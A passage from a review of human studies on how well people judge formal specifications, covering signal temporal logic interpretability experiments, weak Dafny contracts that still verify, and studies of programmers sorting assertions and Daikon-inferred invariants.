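A reader who understands a formula still has to work out what it allows. This matters for robots that plan their own movements, because the planning software may pick any plan that satisfies the specification, so a reviewer has to decide whether all of those plans are acceptable. Siu and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can make this judgement when the specification is written in signal temporal logic (STL). Siu later joined a second team that tried to improve people's judgement.

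A basic condition in STL compares a signal, such as a robot's changing position, with a number, as in `x < 5`. Time limits are written next to the operators, so `G[0,10] (x < 5)` means that x stays below 5 from now until time 10, and `F[0,10] (x < 5)` means that x is below 5 at some point in that period.

### Why one winning plan is not enough

Suppose a blue robot plays capture the flag on a grid of three squares by three. Blue starts at home in the bottom left corner (x = 1, y = 1). The flag is in the bottom right corner (x = 3, y = 1), and a red agent stands still on the square between them. At each step, blue moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home without ever entering red's square. Someone might specify this as follows:

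`F[0,4] (x = 3 and y = 1) and F[5,8] (x = 1 and y = 1)`

The formula requires blue to be at the flag by step 4 and at home at some point from step 5 to step 8. A reader may well picture blue going around red through the middle row, which takes four steps each way, and this plan satisfies the formula and wins. But the formula doesn't mention red, so driving straight through red's square satisfies it too. Of the 33,625 possible eight-step plans, 919 satisfy the formula, and only one of those wins.

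Small changes to the formula produce each of the three answers that Siu and colleagues offered their participants.

| Specification | Plans that satisfy it | Of these, plans that win | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag by step 4, home from step 5 to 8 | 919 | 1 | invalid, blue can lose |
| The same, and never on red's square | 1 | 1 | valid |
| The same, but flag by step 3 | 0 | 0 | invalid, no plan is possible |

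A single losing plan proves that a specification is invalid. Because a winning plan proves only that some plan is possible, the reader needs an argument that covers every plan to be sure that the specification is valid, such as "blue can't enter red's square, must reach the flag, and must be home afterwards".

### The experiment and its main result

The 62 participants each judged 30 cases, which the software drew at random from a set of 60. Each case consisted of a starting map and a specification for the blue team. Some maps had red agents, which never moved. The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols and had a nesting depth of 2 to 4.

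Participants saw some specifications as plain formulas and others in two formats supposed to be easier to understand. The text format replaced the symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested ones. The tree format arranged the conditions as a decision tree. Some algorithms that learn STL formulas from data produce such trees, and machine-learning researchers often describe decision trees as inherently interpretable.

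The 62 participants judged an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly (45%), with a standard deviation of 6.1 cases (20 percentage points). Given the sample size, the average for similar people is likely between about 40% and 50%. Participants did better than if they had picked one of the three answers at random (33%), but no better than if they had answered "valid" every time (about 50%).

Participants may have understood something of the specifications even though they scored lower than they would have by always answering "valid". A reviewer who catches some faults but wrongly rejects some good specifications may be more useful than one who approves everything, even with a lower score. Still, the comparison shows that 45% is not a respectable result for a task with three answers.

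Participants also differed widely. Luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.7 cases out of 30, so most of the spread must come from real differences in ability or effort. A participant one standard deviation above the average got about 20 cases right. Some people could evidently do the task moderately well, and others were probably guessing.

### Valid and invalid specifications

Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, by 0.82 standard deviations (Cohen's d, for which 0.8 is conventionally a large effect), but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose (d = −1.12). Since half of the cases were valid and overall accuracy averaged 45%, accuracy must have been above 50% on valid cases and no more than about 40% on invalid ones.

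Siu and colleagues attribute this to affirmation bias, their term for acceptance bias. They suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the example above, a reader who does this finds the route through the middle row and approves a specification that allows 918 losing plans.

This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't establish it, because participants had to give the right reason as well as the right verdict when a specification was invalid. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between "valid" and "invalid", and tossed it again to choose the reason, would have no bias towards "valid" but would be right on 50% of valid specifications and 25% of invalid ones. A participant with some skill and no bias could score above 50% on the valid specifications and below 40% on the invalid ones. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know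 how often participants called an invalid specification valid, rather than how often they gave a wrong answer about it.

Reviewers will send a faulty specification back if they recognize that something is wrong, even when they misidentify the fault, but nobody will look at it again if they call it valid.

### Format and complexity

Neither the format nor the complexity of the specifications had a significant effect on accuracy. If the three formats were about equally common, each received roughly 620 answers, so a large benefit from English text would probably have shown up. Forgetting what the symbols mean therefore can't be the main difficulty. The hardest part of the task is working out which plans a specification allows, and the text format doesn't help with that. Some participants found the tree format the hardest of the three, and others found it the easiest.

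The result for complexity is weaker. Accuracy fell slightly as specifications became longer or more deeply nested, and Siu and colleagues think stronger influences may have masked a real effect. There were only 60 cases, which also differed in their maps and faults. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

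### Experts and their confidence

After the researchers lowered some self-ratings, 13 of the 62 participants were rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for familiarity with formal methods. Familiarity correlated with the score (ρ = 0.279, p = 0.019) but accounted for only about 8% of the variation in participants' ranks, and not all of the familiar participants did well.

Experts and novices did not differ significantly in how often they chose each answer, so there is no sign that experts were more suspicious of the specifications. With a group of 13, however, the study could detect only a large difference.

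The familiar participants were very confident, and their confidence was not significantly different when they were right and when they were wrong. Among the other 49, confidence was higher for right answers (p = 0.002), but the difference was tiny (d = 0.123). These results don't establish that expertise destroys the link between confidence and accuracy, although Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), who include Siu, come close to claiming this in *Still Tricky Logic*, where they write that expertise "decouples accuracy from confidence". By a rough calculation, a link as strong as that among the other 49 would reach significance in a group of 13 only about one time in three. Even if expertise did remove the link, the loss would matter little, because the link among the other 49 was too weak to be of any practical use.

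The better-supported finding is that the experts were much more confident than the novices but only somewhat more accurate. This is a problem for any team that settles disagreements by deferring to the most confident person. It may also explain why specialists see little need to test whether formulas are readable, since the formulas seem clear to them.

Siu and colleagues defend the experts by arguing that people who work on formal methods usually write specifications or build tools that use them, and seldom check one by hand for unwanted consequences. Checking may be a separate skill, closer to the work of auditors and quality inspectors, who look for ways to break rules.

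### The same pattern in LTL answers

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the trace-matching answers from the LTL study by Greenman and colleagues, in which people judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. They treated traces that satisfied the formula as counterparts of valid specifications and traces that violated it as counterparts of invalid ones.

Accuracy was much higher than in capture the flag. This is unsurprising, because participants had only two answers to choose from, had studied LTL, and had to check only one trace. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones for both kinds of trace in every round, except for violating traces in the last round. In the first of the three rounds that included trace matching, the spreads of right and wrong counts also overlapped for violating traces.

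Siu and colleagues see a parallel with their own results, but the evidence for it is thin. The last round had only 11 students, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. The outcome also depends on which formulas and traces the survey included. Some LTL misconceptions make people accept a trace that violates the formula, while others make them reject one that satisfies it, as when someone believes that red must go off once blue comes on. A survey with more formulas that prompt the second kind of misconception might have shown the opposite pattern.

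### Who had tested the claim

Siu and colleagues ran their experiment because many papers present temporal logic as a way to make robots and learned systems interpretable. They quote, for example, a formula that Aasi and colleagues' software learned from data. In English, it requires that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v_y must be at least 3.31 from time 473 to 490, and that otherwise y must drop below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. Translating the formula into English is much easier than picturing the behaviour it allows, which includes anything before time 470.

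To find out what evidence supported such claims, they searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support their method, but none built the findings into its algorithm. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

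The survey covers only papers that made the claim in particular words, so it would probably have missed research that describes its subject as understandability, such as Czepa and Zdun's experiments. It therefore doesn't show that nobody had studied how well people read temporal logic, but it does show that the researchers who advertised interpretability were not measuring it. This seems to have continued. Hurley and colleagues list six papers with methods for learning interpretable policies, the latest from 2024, and report that none offers evidence from human readers.

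Researchers who call a formula interpretable often mean that it is short and that its symbols refer to something meaningful, such as a position or a speed. By that standard, a formula is more interpretable than a neural network with millions of unnamed parameters. The capture-the-flag result is consistent with this because it concerns a more demanding standard, which is whether people can use the formula to tell if a system will do what they want.

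### Asking readers to show their work

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, a teaching method in which students work on a problem instead of only reading or listening. Participants had to draw example routes before they gave a verdict. The researchers hoped that drawing would make participants explore what a specification allows.

The game was simpler than in 2023. Blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one square of a red agent, but did not have to return home. The specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, and wrote operators such as "always" and "eventually" as words. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Each participant judged ten specifications and earned $15 plus $2 for each right answer.

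The researchers compared three conditions:

- In the control condition, participants read the specification and gave a verdict.
- In the condition without feedback, participants who wanted to answer "valid" first had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the specification. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one losing route that satisfied it.
- In the condition with feedback, they had the same task, but the software rejected any route that violated the specification. After three failed attempts in a row, they could give up and guess, and the researchers scored these guesses as wrong.

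The main results cover 43 of the 55 people who completed the study. The researchers excluded four who thought aloud and eight who had given up on the task.

| Condition | Excluded for giving up | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4 of 17 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, no feedback | 3 of 18 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 1 of 16 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

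Participants in every condition did better than the 50% expected by chance. The three conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.453; the reported F statistic, 0.0804, is probably a misprint for 0.804, which would give that p-value). Drawing routes nearly doubled the time people spent but did not clearly improve their verdicts.

The experiment was too small to show that drawing routes is useless. By a rough calculation from the published averages, its true effect could be anything from 6 percentage points worse to 15 points better than the control. Excluding people who gave up could also hide a benefit, since drawing routes with feedback may keep people from giving up. Almost a quarter of the control group gave up, compared with one person in the feedback group, though these numbers are small.

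Overall accuracy rose from 45% in the 2023 study to 65% in the second, but much of the increase comes from giving participants two possible answers instead of three. Participants in the first study got 18% of the way from random guessing to a perfect score, and those in the second got 30%. The second study also paid more per answer and left out people who had stopped trying.

### What the routes revealed

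The routes that participants drew are more informative than their verdicts, because they show that many participants had trouble producing a single example of permitted behaviour, a more basic task than validation. Without feedback, 34% of the routes did not satisfy the specification, although the instructions required it and a suitable route always existed. Some participants missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored part of the specification altogether. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 routes, or 21%.

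People who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied the specification when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid.

This reversal follows from what the two answers required. Someone who wrongly called a specification valid had to draw three winning routes, which many invalid specifications allow. Those routes were genuine examples but proved nothing about the other routes. Someone who correctly answered "invalid" had to draw a losing route that the specification allowed. Some participants instead drew a losing route that it forbade, so they got credit for spotting a fault without having found one. The 65% therefore probably overstates how often people understood why a specification was faulty.

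Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing routes may focus people's attention on too few possibilities. The exercise asked anyone inclined to answer "valid" to draw winning routes, which encourages the same search for confirming examples that Siu and colleagues blamed in 2023. One participant described a better strategy: "I imagined my robot was “suicidal” and was trying to get tagged". If the robot could not get itself tagged, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in 30 steps. Requiring everyone to try to make blue lose before answering would test this strategy directly.

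Unlike the 2023 study, the follow-up found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. This may be because the 2023 difference came partly from having two kinds of invalid answer, which the follow-up combined into one. But the 43 participants gave only about 430 answers, so the follow-up could have missed a moderate bias. In two of the conditions, answering "invalid" required one route and answering "valid" required three, which gave participants a reason to prefer "invalid".

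Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. After correction for multiple tests, it was not significantly higher for right answers than for wrong ones in any condition. The group without feedback came closest (p = 0.040, against a threshold of about 0.017). People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident both when right (r = 0.320) and when wrong (r = 0.530). Hurley and colleagues write that better performance justified this confidence, but in their analysis such experience had no significant effect on accuracy.

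Each participant answered only ten questions, too few to reliably tell good readers from poor ones. If everyone had the same 65% chance of being right on each question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in their scores, which is what the researchers observed. The study found no effect of education or familiarity with formal methods, but that is not evidence that these make no difference. Only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

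Even experts can easily get a definition wrong. The paper's appendix explains the STL formula `φ U φ′` with the two sides swapped, so that φ′ has to hold until φ does. The mistake did not affect the experiment, which used only "always" and "eventually".

### How far the results extend

Both studies used an artificial game that participants had just learned. An engineer who knows a robot well may think of dangerous behaviour that a newcomer would miss. But the game had a simple goal, fixed opponents and a definite right answer, whereas an engineer must often judge a specification against wishes that nobody has stated exactly. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people struggle with such a simple goal, they will do worse with complicated ones. That is reasonable as far as logic is concerned, but it ignores how familiarity might help. Familiarity could also hurt, since a reader who expects a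 robot to avoid obstacles may not notice that the specification doesn't require it.

In practice, a computer would do much of this checking. When the goal is as exact as "reach the flag and avoid red", software can search for a losing plan without anyone reading the formula. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that their task could be a verification problem, but they needed a goal that a machine can check in order to score the answers. The experiments measure whether people can see the consequences of a specification unaided, which matters most when the goal is too vague for a tool to check.

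Participants had a short introduction and some practice questions, and the follow-up lasted a single session, while most studies that find strong effects of active learning run for a semester or more. So neither experiment shows what people could learn to do with more training. But some researchers call formal specifications inherently interpretable, or propose them as a way for ordinary users to check their robots, and the experiments are a fair test of those claims because they are about people with little training.

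Evidence about experts is much scarcer. Across both studies, about 20 people reported substantial familiarity with formal methods, which need not include practice with STL. *ClarifySTL* (2026) recruited ten graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience of reading and writing STL. They judged whether software had correctly translated English requirements into formulas, and they agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that experienced readers can apply a consistent standard when comparing a formula with a sentence, but they could still have agreed on a misreading, as Vinter and colleagues' participants did with Z.

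Experienced people also report needing help with their own formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how a team with backgrounds in logic wrote specifications of dangerous traffic situations using a program that displays example signals for an STL formula. The team found the program useful for discovering where a formula differed from what they meant, and not only for beginners. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) goes further and aims to let users validate and correct STL specifications without reading the formal notation.

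Participants may have put in less effort because the stakes were low: a mistake in the 2023 study cost them 67 cents. The follow-up provides some evidence that this is not the whole explanation, because participants who had to spend about four minutes on each specification did not clearly outperform those who spent two. But requiring people to spend more time is not the same as giving them responsibility for an accident. Siu and colleagues suggest a payment scheme in which people lose money for mistakes, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. This might make reviewers more reluctant to approve specifications without helping them tell faulty ones from sound ones.

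## Developers working with contract languages and program verifiers

Participants in the capture-the-flag experiments had to work out for themselves what a specification allowed. Developers who use a program verifier get feedback after every change, but the verifier checks only whether the code meets the contract.

JML adds contracts to Java, Verus to Rust, and SPARK to a subset of Ada. Dafny has them built in. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes how developers use AutoProof, a similar tool for the Eiffel language. The developer writes preconditions, postconditions and other annotations in the source code and starts the verifier, which runs without further help and reports what it could prove. The developer then edits the code or the annotations and runs the verifier again. KeY, a verifier for Java programs with JML contracts, also lets the developer guide the proof by hand.

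### How a faulty contract passes

The following Dafny method should subtract a withdrawal from a bank balance and return the rest.

```
method Withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (rest: int)
  requires 0 <= amount <= balance
  ensures 0 <= rest <= balance
{
  rest := balance;
}
```

The code subtracts nothing, so the customer gets the money and keeps the balance. Dafny verifies it without complaint, because the old balance does lie between 0 and the old balance. The postcondition rules out overdrafts but omits the main requirement, `rest == balance - amount`. Other combinations of contract and code give these results:

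| Postcondition | Code | Dafny's answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rest == balance - amount` | returns `balance - amount` | verified | nothing |
| `rest == balance - amount` | returns `balance` | not verified | the code |
| `rest < balance` | returns `balance - amount` | not verified | the contract, which forbids withdrawing 0 |
| `rest == balance - amount` | subtracts 1 in a loop, `amount` times, with no invariant | not verified | a missing hint |
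| `0 <= rest <= balance` | returns `balance - amount` | verified | the contract |
| `0 <= rest <= balance` | returns `balance` | verified | the contract and the code |

In all three failures, Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition, and the developer has to find out why. *Reducing the Barriers to Writing Verified Specifications* (Schiller and Ernst, 2012) describes users who spent a lot of time trying to prove false conditions. Sometimes the tool is the cause. In an experiment reported in *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026), model checkers failed to confirm 14 of 23 assertions about one program. The program's logic was fine, but the tool had approximated some operations too coarsely.

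A developer can also make a failure disappear by weakening the contract. In the second row of the table, changing the postcondition to `0 <= rest <= balance` makes the proof succeed but leaves the bug in place.

Developers may notice a weak postcondition when other verified code relies on it. Dafny checks callers of `Withdraw` against the method's contract and ignores its body, so it can't prove that withdrawing 30 from 100 leaves 70, even if the body is correct. That failure gives the developer a reason to reread the postcondition. But Dafny will still verify a caller that only needs the balance to be non-negative.

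Some tools search for weak contracts. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) cites MutDafny, a mutation tool that makes small changes to the code and checks whether it still verifies. If it does, the contract may be too weak. *DafnyCert* (2026) also deals with the strength of Dafny specifications. A tool of this kind can show that a contract allows two different behaviours, but the developer still has to decide whether both are acceptable.

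Kaufman and Murali scored programmers' judgments of Python assertions, but their participants had no verifier. The studies below measured working time, proof success, the quality of what people wrote, their understanding of code, or their opinion of a tool, but none scored people's judgments of a contract.

### Programming with assertions

In *A detailed Description of two controlled Experiments concerning the Usefulness of Assertions* (2002), Müller, Typke and Hagner tested whether assertions help programmers write and extend code. Their 22 participants were computer science graduate students in Karlsruhe.

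In the first experiment, nine students worked on a C program that differentiates mathematical functions. Each did one task with assertions and one without. Adding the chain rule took an average of 271 minutes with assertions and 398 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.55). Müller and colleagues then divided each student's time by his time on the assertion training, to allow for differences in speed. This lowered the p-value to 0.063, which they counted as significant. The other task, writing two string functions, showed no significant difference by either measure.

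In the second experiment, 13 students wrote the missing main class of a Java graph library. Seven received the rest of the library with assertions, and six received it with the same information in English comments. A random test with about 727,000 method calls then measured the share of checks each program passed. When the students first declared their programs finished, the comment group's median was 3%. The assertion group did better, but not significantly (p = 0.112). Everyone then received a more detailed description of the expected behaviour, either as postconditions or in English, and corrected their programs. After these corrections, the groups hardly differed.

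The researchers calculated that their two experiments had only a 41% and a 52% chance of detecting even a large effect. Their conclusion about effort also depends on how they classified the second task. The technical report classifies it as writing new software and concludes that assertions save effort in maintenance. The published version, Müller, Typke and Hagner's *Two controlled Experiments concerning the Usefulness of Assertions*, classifies it as requiring a deeper understanding of an existing program. Under that classification, the two experiments conflict, because students with assertions tended to take longer in the second one.

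Neither experiment measured whether people could tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one. In the first, five of the nine students had assertions fail while their program ran, and one student's assertions failed 504 times. The counts don't show whether the program or the assertion was wrong in each case.

The report's own examples show how easily an assertion can go wrong. The postcondition for a method that returns a greeting suited to the time of day is too weak, because it accepts "Hello" or "Good night" at any hour. The assertion for a C function that returns y, the square root of x rounded down, includes the check `x < (y+1)*(y+1)`. This is mathematically correct, but when x is 2,147,395,600 or more, the right answer is 46,340, and the square of 46,341 doesn't fit into a 32-bit integer. The product usually wraps round to a negative number, so the assertion rejects the right answer.

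### Writing contracts that verify

Schiller and Ernst wanted to make verification cheap enough to outsource. Their website, VeriWeb, divides the work into small tasks, such as writing the preconditions of one method. If a recorded run of the program contradicts a condition, VeriWeb rejects the condition and shows the user that run.

In a study of VeriWeb, 14 of the 18 programmers hired through an online marketplace finished. Eight used VeriWeb, which runs on the verifier ESC/Java2, and six used ESC/Java2 in the ordinary programming environment Eclipse. After the tutorial, 13 of the 14 made at least one mistake in a quiz on the specification language JML and their tool. They had to annotate a 49-line stack class so that ESC/Java2 could prove that the class and a test program would never throw an unexpected exception, which took 23 annotations.

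VeriWeb users took less time and cost less on average than Eclipse users, but neither difference was significant (one-tailed p = 0.099 for time and 0.069 for cost). Both became significant when Schiller and Ernst left out one Eclipse user, who had 14 years of programming experience and charged only $9 an hour. Leaving out one person in six on such grounds makes the result less convincing.

Recorded runs contradicted 26, 13, 9, 9, 3 and 1 of the conditions that the six Eclipse users wrote. Half of these false conditions lasted two minutes or less, but the average was 34 minutes, so a few must have lasted much longer. False preconditions were especially harmful because users then copied them to the calling methods.

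These numbers don't show how often users misjudge conditions. A user may have typed a condition just to see how the verifier would respond, and the paper doesn't compare the number of false conditions with the number of true ones. The count also leaves out missing conditions, because a recorded run can only contradict written conditions that are too strong.

Schiller and Ernst measured progress by how many annotations a worker still had to add or remove to reach a specification known to verify. The contracts had to guarantee some behavior checked by the test program. For example, the program threw an exception if a new stack was not empty, so the contracts had to guarantee that it was. A contract that was otherwise weak still counted as a success, which suited VeriWeb because it was not meant to establish full correctness. Both groups also received conditions suggested by Daikon, a program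 that infers them from program runs and has been evaluated in separate user studies.

In *Demystifying the Challenges of Formally Specifying API Properties for Runtime Verification*, students specified parts of the standard Java library in a small extension of Java, and 40% of their specifications matched the ground truth perfectly. The paper presents this as a sign that developers can write specifications in a language they feel comfortable with, but the other 60% of the specifications differed from the ground truth in some way. The students also only wrote specifications and did not review any.

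### Finding an invariant for a correct contract

In *Tool-Aided Loop Invariant Development* (2021), Fowler, Kraemer and colleagues gave 272 students in 105 groups a correct contract and correct code, and asked them for the missing loop invariant. The code appends queue Q to queue P by moving one element at a time. The postcondition is `P = #P o #Q`, where `#P` and `#Q` are the original queues and `o` joins two queues. The right invariant is `P o Q = #P o #Q`, which means joining the current queues always gives the same sequence. Students could submit repeated attempts to the RESOLVE verifier.

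Of 256 recorded attempts, 96 were correct. The most common mistakes among the other 160 were these:

| Proposed invariant | Attempts | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| the precondition, which limits the total length | 21 | true throughout, but too weak |
| P has grown by one, or a similar statement | 19 | describes a change, not what stays the same |
| P and Q together have as many elements as at the start | 17 | true throughout, but too weak |
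| an expression with an irrelevant substring operator | 17 | does not describe the loop |
| `#Q = P o Q` | 14 | assumes that P was empty at the start |
| Q is not empty | 13 | false after the last pass |
| the postcondition | 11 | false until the last element has moved |

RESOLVE could reject the invariant about the number of elements only because the postcondition was strong enough. If the postcondition had required only that P end up with the right number of elements, RESOLVE would have accepted this invariant, along with code that replaced every element it moved with a zero. The contract protects developers from a weak invariant, but they have no similar check on whether the contract itself is too weak.

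The students' written explanations suggest that a group can reach a proof without understanding it. In the last of the three semesters, 38 of the 43 groups answered correctly. Fowler and colleagues rated the understanding in 11 groups' explanations as holistic, in 24 as partial and in eight as absent. At least three of those eight groups had therefore found the right invariant without showing that they knew why it worked, though they may have understood more than they wrote. The form of the question also mattered, since groups that answered in an online text box showed holistic understanding more often than earlier groups that filled in a table on paper (p = 0.0095).

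The study measured proof success and understanding of invariants. The exercise included the contract, so the students never had to judge whether it was correct.

### Verified facts as comments

Wu and colleagues studied readers of specifications instead of writers. In their system, a language model writes a C program and assertions about it. Model checkers try to prove the assertions, and the system translates the proven ones into English comments in the code. For 17 programs, the checkers proved 474 of 514 assertions outright.

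In the user study, crowdworkers with a background in information technology had three minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a program. Some saw the program with the comments and others without. The ten questions drew 400 answers, or about 20 for each version of each question. Accuracy was higher with the comments on eight questions and the same on the other two. On a question about the order in which a program prints the vertices of a graph, accuracy was 40% without the comments and 100% with them. Wu and colleagues report no significance test, but eight improvements and no declines would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

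The comments therefore probably helped, which is unsurprising because the researchers built each question around an assertion that the checkers had proved, and readers could often find the answer in a comment. Kaufman and Murali reasonably cite the study as evidence that verified annotations can improve program understanding. But participants never saw the assertions themselves, and all the comments came from proven ones, so the study can't show whether people would notice a wrong or incomplete annotation.

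Some of the annotations had little content. The paper's main example is a bubble sort that also counts its swaps. Viverra starts from the English property that the counter equals the total number of swaps, and turns it into this assertion:

```
*total_swaps = local_total_swaps;
assert(*total_swaps == local_total_swaps);
```

The assertion checks only that the previous line copied a number, so it would hold even if the program counted the swaps wrongly. A second assertion requires only that the array is in order, the same weak condition as in the earlier sorting example. The model checkers proved all ten assertions for this program. But a reader who sees the English property and is told that the tool verified it would believe something that nobody has proved.

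Wu and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that partial specifications may lead users to think the whole program is correct. The proofs also cover only a version of each program in which no loop runs more than five times. The researchers suggest that interfaces should make the scope of each guarantee clear, but did not test whether readers understood that scope.

### What users report

In *How to Put Usability into Focus*, Beckert, Grebing and Böhl (2014) held one group discussion with seven users of the program verifier KeY and another with five users of the proof assistant Isabelle. Most were master's or doctoral students who had used the tool for a thesis. They discussed how they arrive at a specification, where the tool gives them feedback, which steps take the most time and what they do when they get stuck. They also saw mock-ups of new features, such as one that traces a formula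 in the middle of a proof back to the original goal. They had to guess what each feature did before giving an opinion.

Beckert and Grebing report in *Interactive Theorem Proving* that the discussions revealed a gap between the proof users have in mind and the one the prover carries out, which makes the tool hard to guide. There might be an equally large gap between a contract and what the user meant it to say, but a discussion can't reveal a mistake that none of the participants has noticed.

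Questions on programming forums have a similar limitation. In *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025) analysed 1,420 Stack Overflow questions about languages and tools such as Dafny and Verus, then checked the difficulties they identified with 31 practitioners. They describe their study as the first systematic collection of such difficulties. *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark for repairing Verus proofs, cites a 2025 qualitative survey by Brugger, Denis and Müller on the use of program verification in industry and academia.

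These surveys can show what developers find hard, but they probably underrepresent weak contracts. People ask for help when a verifier rejects their work. The programmer who defined "sorted" as strictly increasing, for example, posted a question because the proof failed. Someone whose contract for `Withdraw` allows the balance to stay the same gets a successful proof and has no reason to ask.

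## Sorting correct from incorrect invariants inferred from program runs

Daikon infers conditions from test runs, so some of those it suggested to the programmers in Schiller and Ernst's study were bound to be false. Somebody has to sort the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Two groups of researchers studied how well people do this and reached opposite conclusions.

### How Daikon proposes invariants

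In the literature on Daikon, "invariant" covers preconditions and postconditions as well as conditions that hold throughout. *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* (Nimmer, 2002) describes how Daikon finds them. It adds code that records the values of a program's variables whenever a method starts or returns, and then runs the program's tests. For each of these points, it fills in a fixed set of templates, such as x = a or x ≤ y, with combinations of up to three variables. It drops a candidate as soon as a recorded value violates it. It also drops candidates that could easily have survived by chance, and reports the rest.

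A reported invariant therefore held in the tests but may not hold in general. In one of Nimmer's examples, the tests pushed objects of several types onto a stack but popped only strings. Daikon reported a postcondition that restricted the result of `pop` to strings, which is too strong because it is false for stacks that hold other types of object.

Better tests remove many such mistakes. Nimmer and Ernst, in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, report that 54% of Daikon's suggestions for a stack class were correct when the tests made 32 calls to it, and all were correct with 2,783 calls. But even perfect tests only show what a program does. If Daikon ran the faulty `Withdraw` method that subtracts nothing, it would report that the balance stays the same, and only a person could tell this is wrong.

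### Sorting with a checker

Nimmer and Ernst studied 41 experienced programmers, mostly graduate students at MIT and the University of Washington. Each had up to an hour per class to annotate two of three small Java classes so that the verifier ESC/Java could prove the classes free of run-time errors. Some participants got no help, some got Houdini, a tool that adds provable annotations in the background, and some got classes that already contained Daikon's suggestions. The researchers deliberately based some of these suggestions on poor tests, and in the worst case only 37% were correct.

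Nobody finished the hardest class, a queue. On the other two classes, 36% succeeded without a tool and 71% with either tool (p = 0.03). Participants who started from Daikon's partly false lists were no slower or less accurate in their final annotations than the others. Most said in interviews that removing the wrong suggestions was easy, although some complicated ones took a while. Nimmer and Ernst conclude that "users effortlessly discard poor suggestions".

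However, ESC/Java did much of the sorting. It warned about every annotation that it could not prove, so a participant could often just delete the annotation. The exception was a class that stores sets as trees in an array. In the weaker tests, every parent happened to have a lower index than its child. This was also true of the textbook diagrams that participants received, so some of them believed the condition and spent time trying to get ESC/Java to prove it. ESC/Java's warning did not show that the condition was false, because ESC/Java can also fail to prove true annotations.

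### Sorting without a checker

In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues tested the same skill without a checker. Their participants were 11 graduate students at KAIST and 19 undergraduates at Kyungpook National University, both in South Korea. Each student received one of three Java classes at random: `StackAr` (the stack from Nimmer and Ernst's study), `Matrix`, or `PolyFunction` (which represents polynomials). The students first spent 20 to 25 minutes writing five invariants of their own to get to know the code. They then marked 84 to 127 of Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect. They worked on paper and could not run anything.

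Staats and colleagues told the students to assume that the code was right, so an invariant was correct if the code could never violate it. They left out preconditions because a tester can't know which inputs the code's author meant to allow. As in Kaufman and Murali's study, an invariant could be too weak and still count as correct.

| Class | University | Students | Correct invariants | Misclassified | Incorrect invariants | Misclassified |
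|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `StackAr` | KAIST | 3 | 55 | 9.1% | 30 | 44.5% |
| `Matrix` | KAIST | 4 | 104 | 24.1% | 23 | 26.1% |
| `PolyFunction` | KAIST | 4 | 98 | 28.6% | 26 | 53.9% |
| `StackAr` | Kyungpook | 7 | 55 | 25.5% | 30 | 58.6% |
| `Matrix` | Kyungpook | 6 | 70 | 31.0% | 18 | 39.9% |
| `PolyFunction` | Kyungpook | 6 | 70 | 31.7% | 14 | 45.3% |

These averages come from the paper's table of results, which differs in places from its text. In all six groups, students did worse on incorrect invariants than on correct ones, and the difference was significant at both universities (p = 0.038 at KAIST and 0.004 at Kyungpook). Kaufman and Murali later found the same pattern for assertions written by language models.

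The averages don't show how widely people differed. The three KAIST students who read `StackAr` recognized 49, 50 and 51 of the 55 correct invariants, so a test that used only correct invariants would not have told them apart. But one student caught 29 of the 30 incorrect invariants, while the other two caught 12 and 9.

Some of the invariants counted as misclassified had probably been left blank. Students could leave an invariant unmarked, and Staats and colleagues say they excluded these from their statistics. But the lowest and highest scores for each class all match a whole number of invariants out of the full list, such as 25 out of 55, which suggests that blanks were counted as failures. For one difficult but correct `StackAr` invariant at Kyungpook, three students were right, one was wrong and three gave no answer. The Kyungpook students had 35 minutes for the task, or about 25 seconds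 per invariant, so some may have run out of time. Staats and colleagues were surprised by how often students rejected correct invariants, and the blanks may explain part of this.

Even so, the sorting achieved little. The average Kyungpook student with `StackAr` started with 55 correct invariants and 30 incorrect ones, so 35% of the list was incorrect. After sorting, the student had kept 41 of the correct invariants and up to 18 of the incorrect ones, so up to 30% of the remaining list was incorrect. Someone who used that list to test a new version of the program would get false alarms from the incorrect invariants, and could miss faults that the 14 lost correct invariants would have caught.

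### The invariants that misled most people

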